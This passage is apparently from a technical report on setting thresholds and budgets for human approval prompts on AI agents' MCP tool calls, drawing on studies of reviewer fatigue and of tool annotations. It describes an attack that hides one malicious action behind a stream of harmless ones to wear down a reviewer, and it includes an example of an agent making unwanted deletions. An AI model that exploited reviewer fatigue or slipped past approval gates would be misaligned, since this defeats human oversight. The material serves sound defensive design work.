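It is probably better to get only the probability from the model and have ordinary code compare it with the threshold than to tell the model what each error costs and let it decide whether to prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence appropriately stayed about the same when the penalty for wrong answers rose, but they didn't decline to answer as often as that confidence and the penalty warranted.

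Even a well-calibrated labeler can give inaccurate scores when the mix of tools changes. Suppose it learned from a collection where 20% of tools were destructive, and a host uses it on a collection where only 5% are. Elkan shows how to correct the score, provided that destructive tools look the same in both collections and harmless tools do too. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.08, below the threshold of 0.11.

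If the scores rank tools correctly but their values are unreliable, a host can try each possible threshold on a set of tools whose behavior people have already checked, and keep the one whose errors have the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends something similar for a type of classifier whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. This method works less well for very low thresholds. Among 100 tools that each have a 0.7% chance of being destructive, probably at most one will be destructive, which is too few to choose a threshold with.

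Disagreement over borderline tools also affects what a score means. In the study by Yao and colleagues, two language models given the same written guide and access to the same code disagreed on 11% of the tools. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) handles such disagreement by treating the correct label as a distribution over reviewers instead of a single answer. A probability of 0.1 may then mean that one reviewer in ten would object to what the tool does, even though all of them know exactly what it does, and more evidence about the code wouldn't change this number.

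### When a loss has no obvious price

The threshold depends on the product of d, u and H, so a tenfold error in any of them changes it tenfold. If the average loss in the example were $50,000 instead of $5,000, the threshold for a reviewer who catches 90% would fall from 0.11 to 0.011. The share of unwanted calls, u, may be just as uncertain as the loss.

A host can avoid some of this difficulty by calculating the loss at which a prompt breaks even:

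break-even loss = c / (p × d × u)

For a tool with a 30% chance of being destructive, the break-even loss is about $1,900 if the reviewer catches 90% of unwanted calls and about $12,300 if the reviewer catches 13.6%. A lost customer table is far above either figure whether it is worth $80,000 or $300,000, so the host should prompt without needing to know which value is right.

A more basic objection is that some harms can't be measured on the same scale as lost minutes. If an agent sends one patient's medical records to another, no number of saved 30-second prompts obviously makes up for it. The harm also falls on the patient, while someone else saves the time. Elkan says that costs can be non-monetary, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but they still have to go into the same table. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) acknowledge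 that this is difficult when the costs have different units.

The usual argument for putting both errors in dollars is that every threshold implies a price, whether or not anyone chose it. A host that prompts the user only above a threshold of 0.5, with a 50-cent prompt and a 90% catch rate, acts as if an unwanted call lost about $1,100 on average. If the tool handles medical records, the host would probably change the threshold after seeing that figure. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't show that the user's time can be traded against the patient's privacy. The host may have a duty to the patient that doesn't depend on how much time its users save.

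*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) combines the two views. It puts interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and privacy costs on a common scale, but doesn't allow an agent to act outside the conversation unless it knows it has authorization. The agent may still ask for permission. Costs are compared only among the actions this rule permits, so convenience can't justify an unauthorized action.

### Capping the miss rate

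The Neyman–Pearson approach, from statistical hypothesis testing, limits how often misses happen instead of assigning a cost to each one. The host sets the highest miss rate it will accept, such as 5%, and then chooses the threshold that produces the fewest false alarms within that limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts this with the cost-based approach, which requires known costs and doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

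A threshold set to miss exactly 5% of a sample of known destructive tools will often miss more than 5% of new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this way of setting a threshold on 1,000 sets of data, and the true error rate was below 5% in only about half of them. The sample is about as likely to be easier to classify than average as it is to be harder, and when it is easier, the threshold exceeds the limit on new cases.

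They solve this with a stricter threshold that depends on the sample size. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, a host must test the labeler on at least 59 destructive tools that weren't used to build it. With exactly 59, the threshold must be low enough to catch all of them. A labeler that missed 5% of destructive tools would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048).

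| Destructive tools in the sample | Highest miss rate to rule out | Misses allowed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Impossible to guarantee |
| 59 | 5% | 0 |
| 500 | 5% | 16 |
| 299 | 1% | 0 |

The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated. With poor scores, the host still meets its limit on misses but has to accept more false alarms. The guarantee requires the tools in the sample to be independent of each other and similar to the tools the host will see later. Tong and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation, and it is a serious one for agents. Fifty-nine tools from three servers are not 59 independent examples, because each developer tends to name and write their tools in the same way.

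A low miss rate can require many prompts. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of having every host prompt for approval unless a tool's annotation declared it read-only or non-destructive. Across pairings of destructive tools with 25 applications, the share in which a call would run without approval fell from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that their extractor had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairings with a prompt rose from 32.5% to 82.6%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found the same trade-off when limiting missed detections in language model outputs. False alarms were more common for the model with more safe outputs.

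A cap on the labeler's misses can also give a false impression of safety, since it doesn't account for the reviewer. Suppose the labeler misses 5% of destructive tools and the reviewer catches 13.6% of unwanted calls. If all the tools are used equally, the two together stop only 12.9% of unwanted calls, compared with 12.2% if the labeler missed 10% of the tools. Halving the miss rate here adds less than one percentage point of protection and possibly a large number of prompts. The cost formula accounts for this because it includes the reviewer's catch rate.

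The cap also counts every missed tool equally, whether it sends payments or deletes drafts. A host could set a cap of 1% for tools that might affect outsiders and 10% for tools that only change local files. It would then need a separate sample for each group, and 299 independent examples of tools that send payments might be hard to find.

A cap seems most useful for harms to which a host refuses to assign a cost, as long as the gate behind the label is strong. For ordinary losses, a rough cost estimate is probably better than a round number like 5%, because the estimate can reflect the size of the loss and the quality of the reviewer.

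### Leaving uncertain tools for investigation

So far, the host has had to label every tool immediately. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow analyzed a third option for pattern recognition systems, declining to classify a case. Franc and colleagues give the general rule that a system should decline when the expected cost of its best available label exceeds the cost of declining. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) credits this idea as the source of its own choice between executing an agent's action, asking a person and refusing.

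An approval prompt also defers the decision, but the user then has to decide each call separately. Investigating a tool means having somebody read its code once and settle the label for all later calls. The number of calls therefore matters again, because the investigation takes a fixed amount of work while its benefits grow with use.

Suppose that an investigation takes an hour, costs $60 and always gives the right answer. With the 90% catch rate and the other figures from the example, the best choice depends on how many calls the tool will receive:

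| Expected calls | Label safe if p is | Investigate if p is | Label dangerous if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below 0.11 | Never | Above 0.11 |
| 500 | Below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.76 | Above 0.76 |
| 10,000 | Below 0.0015 | 0.0015 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

An hour of reading is worthwhile for a tool that an agent will call 10,000 times, unless the right label is already almost certain. If the agent will call the tool only 100 times, guessing is cheaper. Tools near the threshold of 0.11 are the most worth investigating, because that is where either label is most likely to be an expensive mistake.

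Investigation is worth much less if the gate is weak. With a 13.6% catch rate and 500 calls, the range in which it is worthwhile shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.76. Learning that a tool is destructive doesn't help much if the only response is a prompt that the user will probably approve. Investigation could still be worthwhile if it leads to another response, such as removing the tool's write access.

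A security team may not know what an hour of its time is worth but may know that it can review 50 tools a month. Franc and colleagues prove that such a limit leads to the same kind of rule as a fixed cost per review. The system ranks cases by the expected cost of deciding without further information and sets aside those with the highest cost, up to the limit. For tools, the ranking should also account for the number of calls and how much a correct label would save.

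Chow's rule also relies on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. With separate thresholds, a labeler that is overconfident only when it calls tools safe would send more of those tools for investigation.

A host can also cap both error rates and investigate the tools it can't label within those caps. If harmless and destructive tools look too much alike, a host that labels every tool can't keep both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate low, wherever it sets the threshold. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, let a classifier leave some cases undecided so that it can keep both error rates within their limits on the rest. On data about whether defendants reoffended, a conventional method that limited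 one error rate to 25% typically left the other well above 25%, while their method usually kept both below it.

Rava and Gang's limits apply only to the cases the classifier decides. A labeler could meet a 5% limit on misses and a 15% limit on false alarms by labeling the easy tools, such as `list_files` and `delete_file`, and leaving every ambiguous one undecided. Their method leaves as few cases undecided as it can, but with a poor score it may still leave far more than anyone has time to investigate.

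## Where to set the threshold when prompts weaken the reviewer

The fixed-cost formula treats the reviewer's catch rate as a constant, but the threshold can change it. If a host lowers its threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, it labels more tools dangerous and the reviewer sees more prompts. If the extra prompts make the reviewer less attentive, the catch rate falls and every prompt gives less protection, including prompts for tools that were already above the old threshold.

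A host that keeps putting the latest catch rate into the fixed-cost formula could switch back and forth between prompting and not prompting indefinitely. In the earlier example, a prompt costs $0.50 and a call to a destructive tool loses $5 on average, so a catch rate of 17% gives a threshold of 0.59. If the prompts then tire the reviewer until the catch rate falls to 5%, the formula gives 2 and the host stops prompting. After the reviewer rests, the catch rate returns to 17% and the host starts prompting again.

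A host that aims for a fixed level of safety has a worse problem, because it sends more calls to review when the reviewer is weaker. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an agent's cases a person must review for the whole system to reach a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the share of cases going to review by 23 percentage points on average. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person. The calculation assumes that workload doesn't affect how well reviewers do. If the extra cases made them worse, the host would need even more review and might never reach its target.

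Patent offices provide some evidence that people become more lenient when they have less time for each case. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. The cause was time pressure rather than fatigue, but a reviewer with 200 prompts to answer also has less time for each.

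### The full cost of one more prompt

Let G be the expected loss among the gated calls still to come, meaning what those calls would lose on average if the reviewer approved them all. A reviewer with catch rate d prevents d × G of that loss. If one more prompt lowers the catch rate by Δd, the reviewer prevents only (d − Δd) × G. The difference belongs in the cost of the prompt:

full cost of a prompt = c + Δd × G

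The numbers in this example are illustrative. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over 50 prompts. If the decline is steady, each prompt lowers the catch rate by 0.12 / 50 = 0.0024. Suppose 50 more calls to destructive tools will reach the reviewer, each with an expected loss of $5, so G is $250. With one more prompt, the reviewer prevents 0.0024 × $250 = $0.60 less harm. The prompt's full cost is then $1.10, more than twice the $0.50 cost of the user's time.

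The threshold becomes (c + Δd × G) / (d × u × H). With a catch rate of 17%, a prompt on a tool that is certainly destructive saves $0.85, so the threshold is $1.10 / $0.85, or about 1.3. Because this is above 1, the host shouldn't add the prompt even if it is sure the tool is destructive. With 20 calls remaining instead of 50, the full cost falls to $0.74 and the threshold to 0.87.

Large losses no longer guarantee a low threshold. Under the fixed-cost formula, making every loss 100 times larger divides the threshold by 100, from 0.59 to 0.006. But the losses from calls that the reviewer might now miss also become 100 times larger, so with the full cost, the threshold only falls from 1.3 to 0.71. It falls much further, to about 0.013, if the new tool's losses are 100 times larger and the other tools' losses stay the same. So a prompt is most worthwhile when the call is more dangerous than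 the calls the prompt draws attention away from.

How much a prompt weakens the reviewer also depends on when it appears. A prompt at nine in the morning can weaken the reviewer for the rest of the day, while the last one before a break may have no effect.

Δd is the least certain number here. If half of the drop came from careless testers reaching 50 prompts sooner, rather than from each person's own decline, the extra cost is $0.30. Over runs as short as those in Yan's experiment, the extra cost could be close to zero. The full cost of the prompt in the example is therefore between $0.50 and $1.10, and nobody has the data to narrow that range.

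### A labeler that misses more but protects better

Suppose an agent makes three harmful tool calls in a day, all near the end. A selective labeler sends the reviewer 20 prompts, which include two of the harmful calls. A cautious labeler sends 200 prompts, which include all three.

| | Selective labeler | Cautious labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful calls shown to the reviewer | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
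| Catch rate when they appear | 17% | 5% |
| Harmful calls caught, on average | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The cautious labeler leads to fewer than half as many catches as the selective one. Anyone who compared only their miss rates would still choose the cautious labeler, because it misses no harmful calls while the selective one misses a third of them.

The table slightly overstates how many harmful calls the selective labeler catches. If the catch rate declined steadily, it would be about 12% by the twentieth prompt, and the selective labeler would catch 0.25 harmful calls, still more than the cautious labeler's 0.15. The order of the calls matters more. The cautious labeler would catch 0.51 harmful calls if all three came first thing in the morning, but only about 0.2 if they came at random times.

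The cautious labeler does better whenever its reviewer's catch rate is more than two-thirds of the other reviewer's, which here means above about 11%. A team can check this for its own reviewers without knowing the whole fatigue curve. But neither labeler works well with reviewers like these, because on average more than two and a half of the three harmful calls still run.

### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

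In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan tested the same idea on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Most were deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised deletion command. Turan labeled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard built from fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and escalated it to a person if the score reached a threshold. These were the costs of each decision:

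| Turan's label | Run without asking | Escalate to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Turan set the penalty for running an action that should be blocked at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. With a reviewer who never tires, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. This result owed a lot to the 50-to-1 ratio. The set contains only 42 safe actions, so eliminating every false alarm would save 42 points, while letting a single action run that should be blocked adds 49. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

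Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. The 83 dangerous actions include both those that need approval and those that should be blocked.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
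|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones, while escalating every action let through about 47. Partial escalation does better only because of the assumed fatigue, since a perfect reviewer who never tired would let none through if every action were escalated. Turan says this result follows from the model and is not a finding about real people.

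The assumed curve is plausible. Anthropic's testers started at 17% and lost about 0.24 percentage points per prompt, or about 1.4% of their starting rate. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and loses two points per prompt, or 2% of its starting rate.

The low starting rate makes the result less important, though. If the reviewer caught only 17% as many dangerous actions at every stage, the best share to escalate would still be 64%, because catches would shrink in the same proportion at every escalation rate. But the advantage over escalating everything would fall from 15 percentage points to less than three.

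The danger labels are also debatable. Turan had a language model label the set as three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. A sensible person might therefore have allowed some of the "dangerous" actions that the simulated reviewer let through. The simulation also counts a missed approval the same as a missed block, although the cost table weights the missed block ten times as heavily.

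An attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard with a higher threshold, which escalated 26% of routine actions, never let it through before the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it did no better than the first guard. These figures assume that the malicious action always reaches the reviewer, which is less certain with the higher threshold.

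### Earlier work on tired and busy experts

The idea that an alarm's setting should depend on the person who answers it is at least 40 years old. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modeled an automatic alarm and its human operator as one detection system, like those in cockpits and power plants. Designers usually set the alarm for its own best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting was not the best for the alarm and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

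More recently, researchers have called the problem "learning to defer". A model learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Turan credits two such systems, each covering part of what a host needs.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning suspected fraud cases for review. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly, then assigns all the cases in a batch to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In DeCCaF, an analyst's error rate depends on the case but not on how many cases the analyst has already reviewed. An analyst with a capacity of fifty cases a day would therefore be treated as equally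 reliable on the first and the fiftieth, but could not be assigned a fifty-first.

FALCON, introduced in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), models the fatigue that DeCCaF leaves out. Its simulated expert improves over the first few cases and then declines along an S-shaped curve. FALCON bases each decision partly on how many cases it has already passed to the expert. It also keeps the expert's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. An easy case may therefore go to the machine because the expert will be more useful later.

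FALCON helped more when the expert tired quickly. On a 100-point summary of accuracy, it beat the best rival by less than one point when the expert stayed sharp and by five points when the expert tired rapidly, provided that each method had trained on that pattern of fatigue. It also did best with a decline taken from real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings, though Anthropic's testers declined much more steeply. The tests used image classification and counted every mistake equally, so they don't show how to give a payment more protection than a scratch file.

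The warm-up in FALCON's curve corrects the full-cost formula. If a reviewer's first few prompts of the day make them more alert, Δd is negative for those prompts, and their full cost is less than the cost of the user's time alone.

### Setting a budget for prompts

With a fixed threshold, the number of prompts a reviewer receives grows with the number of actions the agent takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a 1% false-alarm rate, which produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million. A host can instead start from the number of prompts a reviewer can handle and work out which tools should trigger them.

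To do this, it ranks the tools by the harm that one prompt prevents, d × p × u × H. If the reviewer judges all prompts about equally well, d doesn't affect the order, and the host can rank by the expected loss per call, p × u × H. It then works down the list until the prompts add up to the budget. This invented example has five tools:

| Tool | Probability of being destructive | Average loss per call if destructive | Expected loss per call | Calls per day |
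|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_payment` | 0.95 | $40 | $38.00 | 4 |
| `delete_records` | 1.00 | $4 | $4.00 | 24 |
| `sync_workspace` | 0.30 | $5 | $1.50 | 12 |
| `update_ticket` | 0.40 | $1 | $0.40 | 60 |
| `search_tickets` | 0.02 | $4 | $0.08 | 200 |

`update_ticket` is more likely to be destructive than `sync_workspace` but ranks below it, because it has less to destroy.

The host also has to choose the size of the budget. The next table assumes that the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stays there, and that the calls arrive in random order.

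| Tools that prompt | Prompts per day | Average catch rate | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_payment` | 4 | 16.6% | $25 |
| The above and `delete_records` | 28 | 13.8% | $34 |
| The above and `sync_workspace` | 40 | 12.3% | $33 |
| The above and `update_ticket` | 100 | 8.1% | $23 |
| All five | 300 | 6.0% | $18 |

Protection is greatest at 28 prompts. Beyond that, even without counting the user's time, prompting for another tool lets through more harm than it prevents, because the user reviews payments and deletions less carefully. Prompting for all 300 calls prevents less harm than prompting for only the four payments.

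If each prompt also costs $0.50 of the user's time, the best budget is only four prompts. The 24 prompts for `delete_records` cost $12 and prevent about $9 of additional harm. If the reviewer caught three times as many unwanted calls at every stage, the best budget would be 28 prompts.

The software has to enforce the budget. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave agents built on eight language models a limit on how many questions they could ask while doing customer-service tasks for simulated users. They measured the burden on the user by the number of questions, how hard each was to read and whether it was worth asking. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by 16%. Enforced limits did much more:

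| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in burden on the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 49% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total task score, but they earned much of it without asking anything, so the figure overstates how well they did under the limit. The questions were mostly about what the user wanted, and confirmations that a company's policy required didn't count toward the limit, so the experiment doesn't show that limiting permission prompts is safe. A host could still copy the exemption and always prompt for payments.

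A daily limit on prompts may be too coarse. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues varied how quickly alarms appeared and what share of them mattered. The pace affected how well people detected the important alarms, but the share didn't. Together with Ancker and colleagues' finding about reminders per visit, this suggests that a host also needs a limit for shorter periods, such as an hour.

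### A day with unusually many dangerous calls

A review budget based on an average day can be too small on a busy one. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examined how much human review an automated fraud system would need. On one dataset, an average of 46% of events needed review, which is within a 50% limit, but the workload exceeded that limit in about 41% of the periods. Alves and colleagues set capacity for each batch of cases for a similar reason, since balancing an analyst's work over a month doesn't balance it every day.

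Suppose the host in the example has a budget of 28 prompts. One day the agent misunderstands a cleanup job and makes 100 deletions instead of 24, and ten of them are unwanted. The four payments use part of the budget, which leaves 24 prompts for the deletions. The result depends on what happens to the other 76:

| After the 28th prompt | Unwanted deletions refused | Unwanted deletions on hold | Unwanted deletions that run |
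|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining deletions run unchecked | 0.3 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Host ignores the budget and keeps prompting | 0.8 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Remaining deletions wait | 0.3 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

If the remaining deletions run unchecked, the budget is worse than no budget. It normally saves the reviewer's attention by skipping calls that are probably harmless. In this case, the skipped calls are as dangerous as the ones shown, so having a tired reviewer check them is better than letting them run unchecked.

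Making the deletions wait is much safer, but about 68 legitimate ones wait too. This is probably acceptable because deletions are seldom urgent, and a jump from 24 to 100 is a good reason for somebody to look at the whole job. Making calls wait would be a bad rule for `search_tickets`. A host therefore needs to decide in advance, for each tool, whether calls beyond the budget should run or wait. An attacker could also use up the budget with decoys, so it makes sense to reserve some prompts for the tools at the top of the list.

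Human reviewers may ration their own attention in much the same way. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modeled a team that checks AI-written drafts while other work waits in a queue. A reviewer in the model checks a draft only if its probability of containing an error exceeds this threshold:

threshold = price of attention / (effectiveness of review × loss from an error)

This closely resembles the fixed-cost formula, except that each minute of the reviewer's attention counts for more as the queue grows, because it delays every draft still waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo then made risky drafts more common without changing the total number of drafts. Because risky drafts take longer to check, the average wait more than doubled, and the threshold rose from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 20% chance of an error would get a check on an ordinary day but not on the day when errors were most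 common.

The reviewers in the model skip checks to minimize the total harm from errors and delays, not out of carelessness. The result is theoretical, with invented parameters, and it concerns waiting time rather than fatigue. But a permission prompt also makes an agent wait, so a tired reviewer with a long queue would have both reasons to skip checks. A host that lets calls run once the budget is gone likewise raises its threshold when many calls need checking.

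The number of refusals, like the approval rate, may not show that anything is wrong. Suppose a reviewer normally sees 10 harmful calls a day and catches 20% of them, but on a bad day sees 20 and catches 10%. The log shows two refusals on both days, but 18 harmful calls ran on the bad day instead of the usual eight. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond only to errors that somebody detected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it.

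*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes two safeguards for a system that handles more cases automatically when its operators are busy. The system keeps a record of every case it didn't show them, and it regularly makes them review a sample. For an agent's host, the sample would come from calls that ran without a prompt. Reviewing those calls can't undo a deletion, but it shows whether the ranking put the dangerous tools at the top. The host could also measure the catch rate by occasionally showing a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers, although each test uses up one of the day's prompts.

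## What to assume about a tool nobody has labeled

The thresholds in the last two sections start from an estimate of how likely a tool is to be destructive. When a server sends no annotations, the host has little to base that estimate on, but it still has to handle the first call. It can assume the tool is either dangerous or safe until somebody shows otherwise. For a large share of today's tools, that default determines whether the user sees a prompt.

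### How many tools have no label

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official MCP registry that users download and run on their own machines. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of remote servers, which a provider hosts and agents reach over the internet, only 26.0% of tools had no annotations.

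Much of the gap comes from one publisher, Pipeworx. It runs 1,274 of the 4,838 servers that answered the census, and its 44,227 tools all have the same four fields filled in, mostly from a template.

| Tools counted | Number | Share with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| On remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| On remote servers, without Pipeworx | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| On a random sample of local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |

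The remaining gap of about 12 percentage points could reflect a real difference between remote and local servers, or just chance. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. One developer's choice can therefore cover hundreds of tools. The largest server had 300, or 11% of all tools in the sample.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found no annotations on 1,531 of 1,856 tools, or 82%. Afsar found a lower rate, 41.5%, in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so people who install only well-known servers will probably encounter fewer unlabeled tools. Probably about half of the tools a user might connect have no label, though the share varies widely depending on where the user looks.

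In the census, developers explicitly marked only 3.1% of tools as destructive (3.2% without Pipeworx). A host that follows MCP's defaults also treats every unannotated tool as potentially destructive. So for each tool marked destructive by its developer, at least eight others get the same treatment only because nobody filled in the fields, or about 15 if Pipeworx is left out.

### How likely an unlabeled tool is to be destructive

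The 3.1% figure is based on how tools are labeled rather than what they do. The best figure for behavior comes from the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues checked in full, where 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. Their language models classified some reversible actions as destructive, and correcting for that would lower the figure to perhaps 18% or 19%.

This rate covers all tools, labeled or not, but it is a reasonable first guess for an unlabeled one. Afsar's all-or-nothing pattern suggests that developers don't label only their safe tools, so a missing label mostly reflects the developer's habits and carries little information about the particular tool.

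For a tool with a 21% chance of being destructive, the fixed-cost formula's recommendation depends on how many unwanted calls the reviewer catches. In the earlier example, a prompt costs $0.50 and a call to a destructive tool loses $5 on average. If the reviewer catches 90% of unwanted calls, prompting prevents about 95 cents of harm per call, so the host should assume the tool is dangerous. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, prompting prevents about 14 cents of harm per call, which is less than it costs.

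The right default therefore depends on the gate and on what the server can access. An unlabeled tool on a weather server can't do much damage, so the host could let it run. An unlabeled tool with access to a company's bank account should trigger a prompt, because with a possible loss of $500,000, the threshold falls below 1% even with the weak reviewer.

### The case for assuming danger

People who favor the cautious default usually appeal to the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included in a 1975 list of design rules for computer security. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless it has been explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If the system instead allows everyone who isn't explicitly excluded, a mistake tends to let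 in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

MCP's defaults follow the same reasoning, and the Model Context Protocol blog calls them deliberately cautious. The designers made annotations optional to make servers easy to write, and the blog acknowledges that coverage is uneven as a result. The defaults are supposed to cover the gaps.

Saltzer and Schroeder's point about mistakes applies well to tools. ChatGPT had listed Taylor's article-fetching tools as write tools, and Taylor had a fix the same evening. Users complained on OpenAI's forum when ChatGPT started asking for confirmation of calls they considered harmless. One of them, in *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, called it tedious to keep allowing read-only queries.

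An under-labeled tool gives no such signal. Suppose an agent calls such a tool 50 times a month, and one call in 1,000 is unwanted. After three months, there is an 86% chance that nothing has gone wrong. During that time, the tool looks like one with a correct label, except that it runs a little faster than the tools with prompts. When harm does occur, the user may blame the agent and never check the label.

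If a host assumes an unlabeled tool is dangerous, its mistakes are mostly needless prompts, which people notice and report, whereas mistakes from assuming safety stay in place until they hurt somebody. This difference is a better argument for the cautious default than the size of the losses alone, because it holds even when a miss and a false alarm do about the same harm at first.

The argument holds only if somebody sees the error and can fix it. Taylor commented that other MCP clients had not displayed the tools as writes. Without ChatGPT's interface, the hints might have stayed missing for years. Users who see needless prompts usually can't edit the server, so they wait for the developer or switch the prompts off.

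An approval prompt is also a weaker safeguard than the one Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. Their systems refused access, while a host that assumes a tool is dangerous only prompts the user, who usually approves. Codex CLI comes closer to a fail-safe default when it runs without an interactive user. In the test by Yao and colleagues, it refused to delete a note because nobody was there to approve the deletion.

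### The case against

But the same 1975 list also includes psychological acceptability, the principle that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A host that prompted for every unannotated tool would prompt on every call to at least 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample. If unlabeled tools resemble the ones in the 40 repositories and agents call them all equally often, about four in five of those prompts would be for harmless tools. That many extra prompts wear down the reviewer's attention.

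Some users stop using an agent when it asks for permission too often. In *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission*, the maintainer of a company's internal tools reported that new permission requests disrupted people's work so much that they could no longer use ChatGPT productively. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more annotations than exist today.

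Both forum threads also show that a correct label doesn't always help. The tools already had the read-only hint, and ChatGPT still asked for confirmation. In one thread, a user recommended setting the destructive hint to false and adding the server again, but people in the other thread had already set that hint and still got the prompts. If labeling a tool correctly doesn't remove the prompt, developers have no reason to do it, and the corrections that justify the cautious default won't happen.

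More often, the error runs the other way, and the host doesn't apply the default. Yao and colleagues found that the destructive hint made no difference to an ordinary call in 39 of 41 open-source hosts, all except Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Whether those 39 hosts prompt the user doesn't depend on the hint, so MCP's rule that an unlabeled tool counts as destructive provides no protection there.

### Tools and hosts that leave the question to each other

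A server can also ask the user itself, through an MCP feature called elicitation. The server sends a question, and the host passes it on to the user if it supports the feature. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for dropping a whole database asks the user first, but goes ahead without asking if the host can't pass the question on. Cline and LibreChat by default neither pass on such questions nor prompt before calls, so on either host the tool deletes the database without the user being asked.

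The developers of these servers may leave out a confirmation step because they expect the host to provide one, not because they are careless. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the 41 hosts don't. The makers of developer kits, in turn, expect whoever builds the application to add an approval step.

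Yao and colleagues measured how often destructive tools could run without a person's approval. They took 269 destructive tools from a sample of 1,000 repositories and paired each with 25 open-source applications. For every pair, they worked out from the source code whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings.

| What happens by default | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The host prompts the user | 31.9% |
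| The server asks through the host | 2.0% |
| The server asks in another way, such as a web page | 0.9% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% |
| A language model decides | 3.9% |
| The call runs with no approval step | 60.7% |

The host's behavior explains nearly all of this. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and an estimated 90% of the servers' destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. About a fifth of destructive tools carry a destructive annotation, but hardly any host acts on it.

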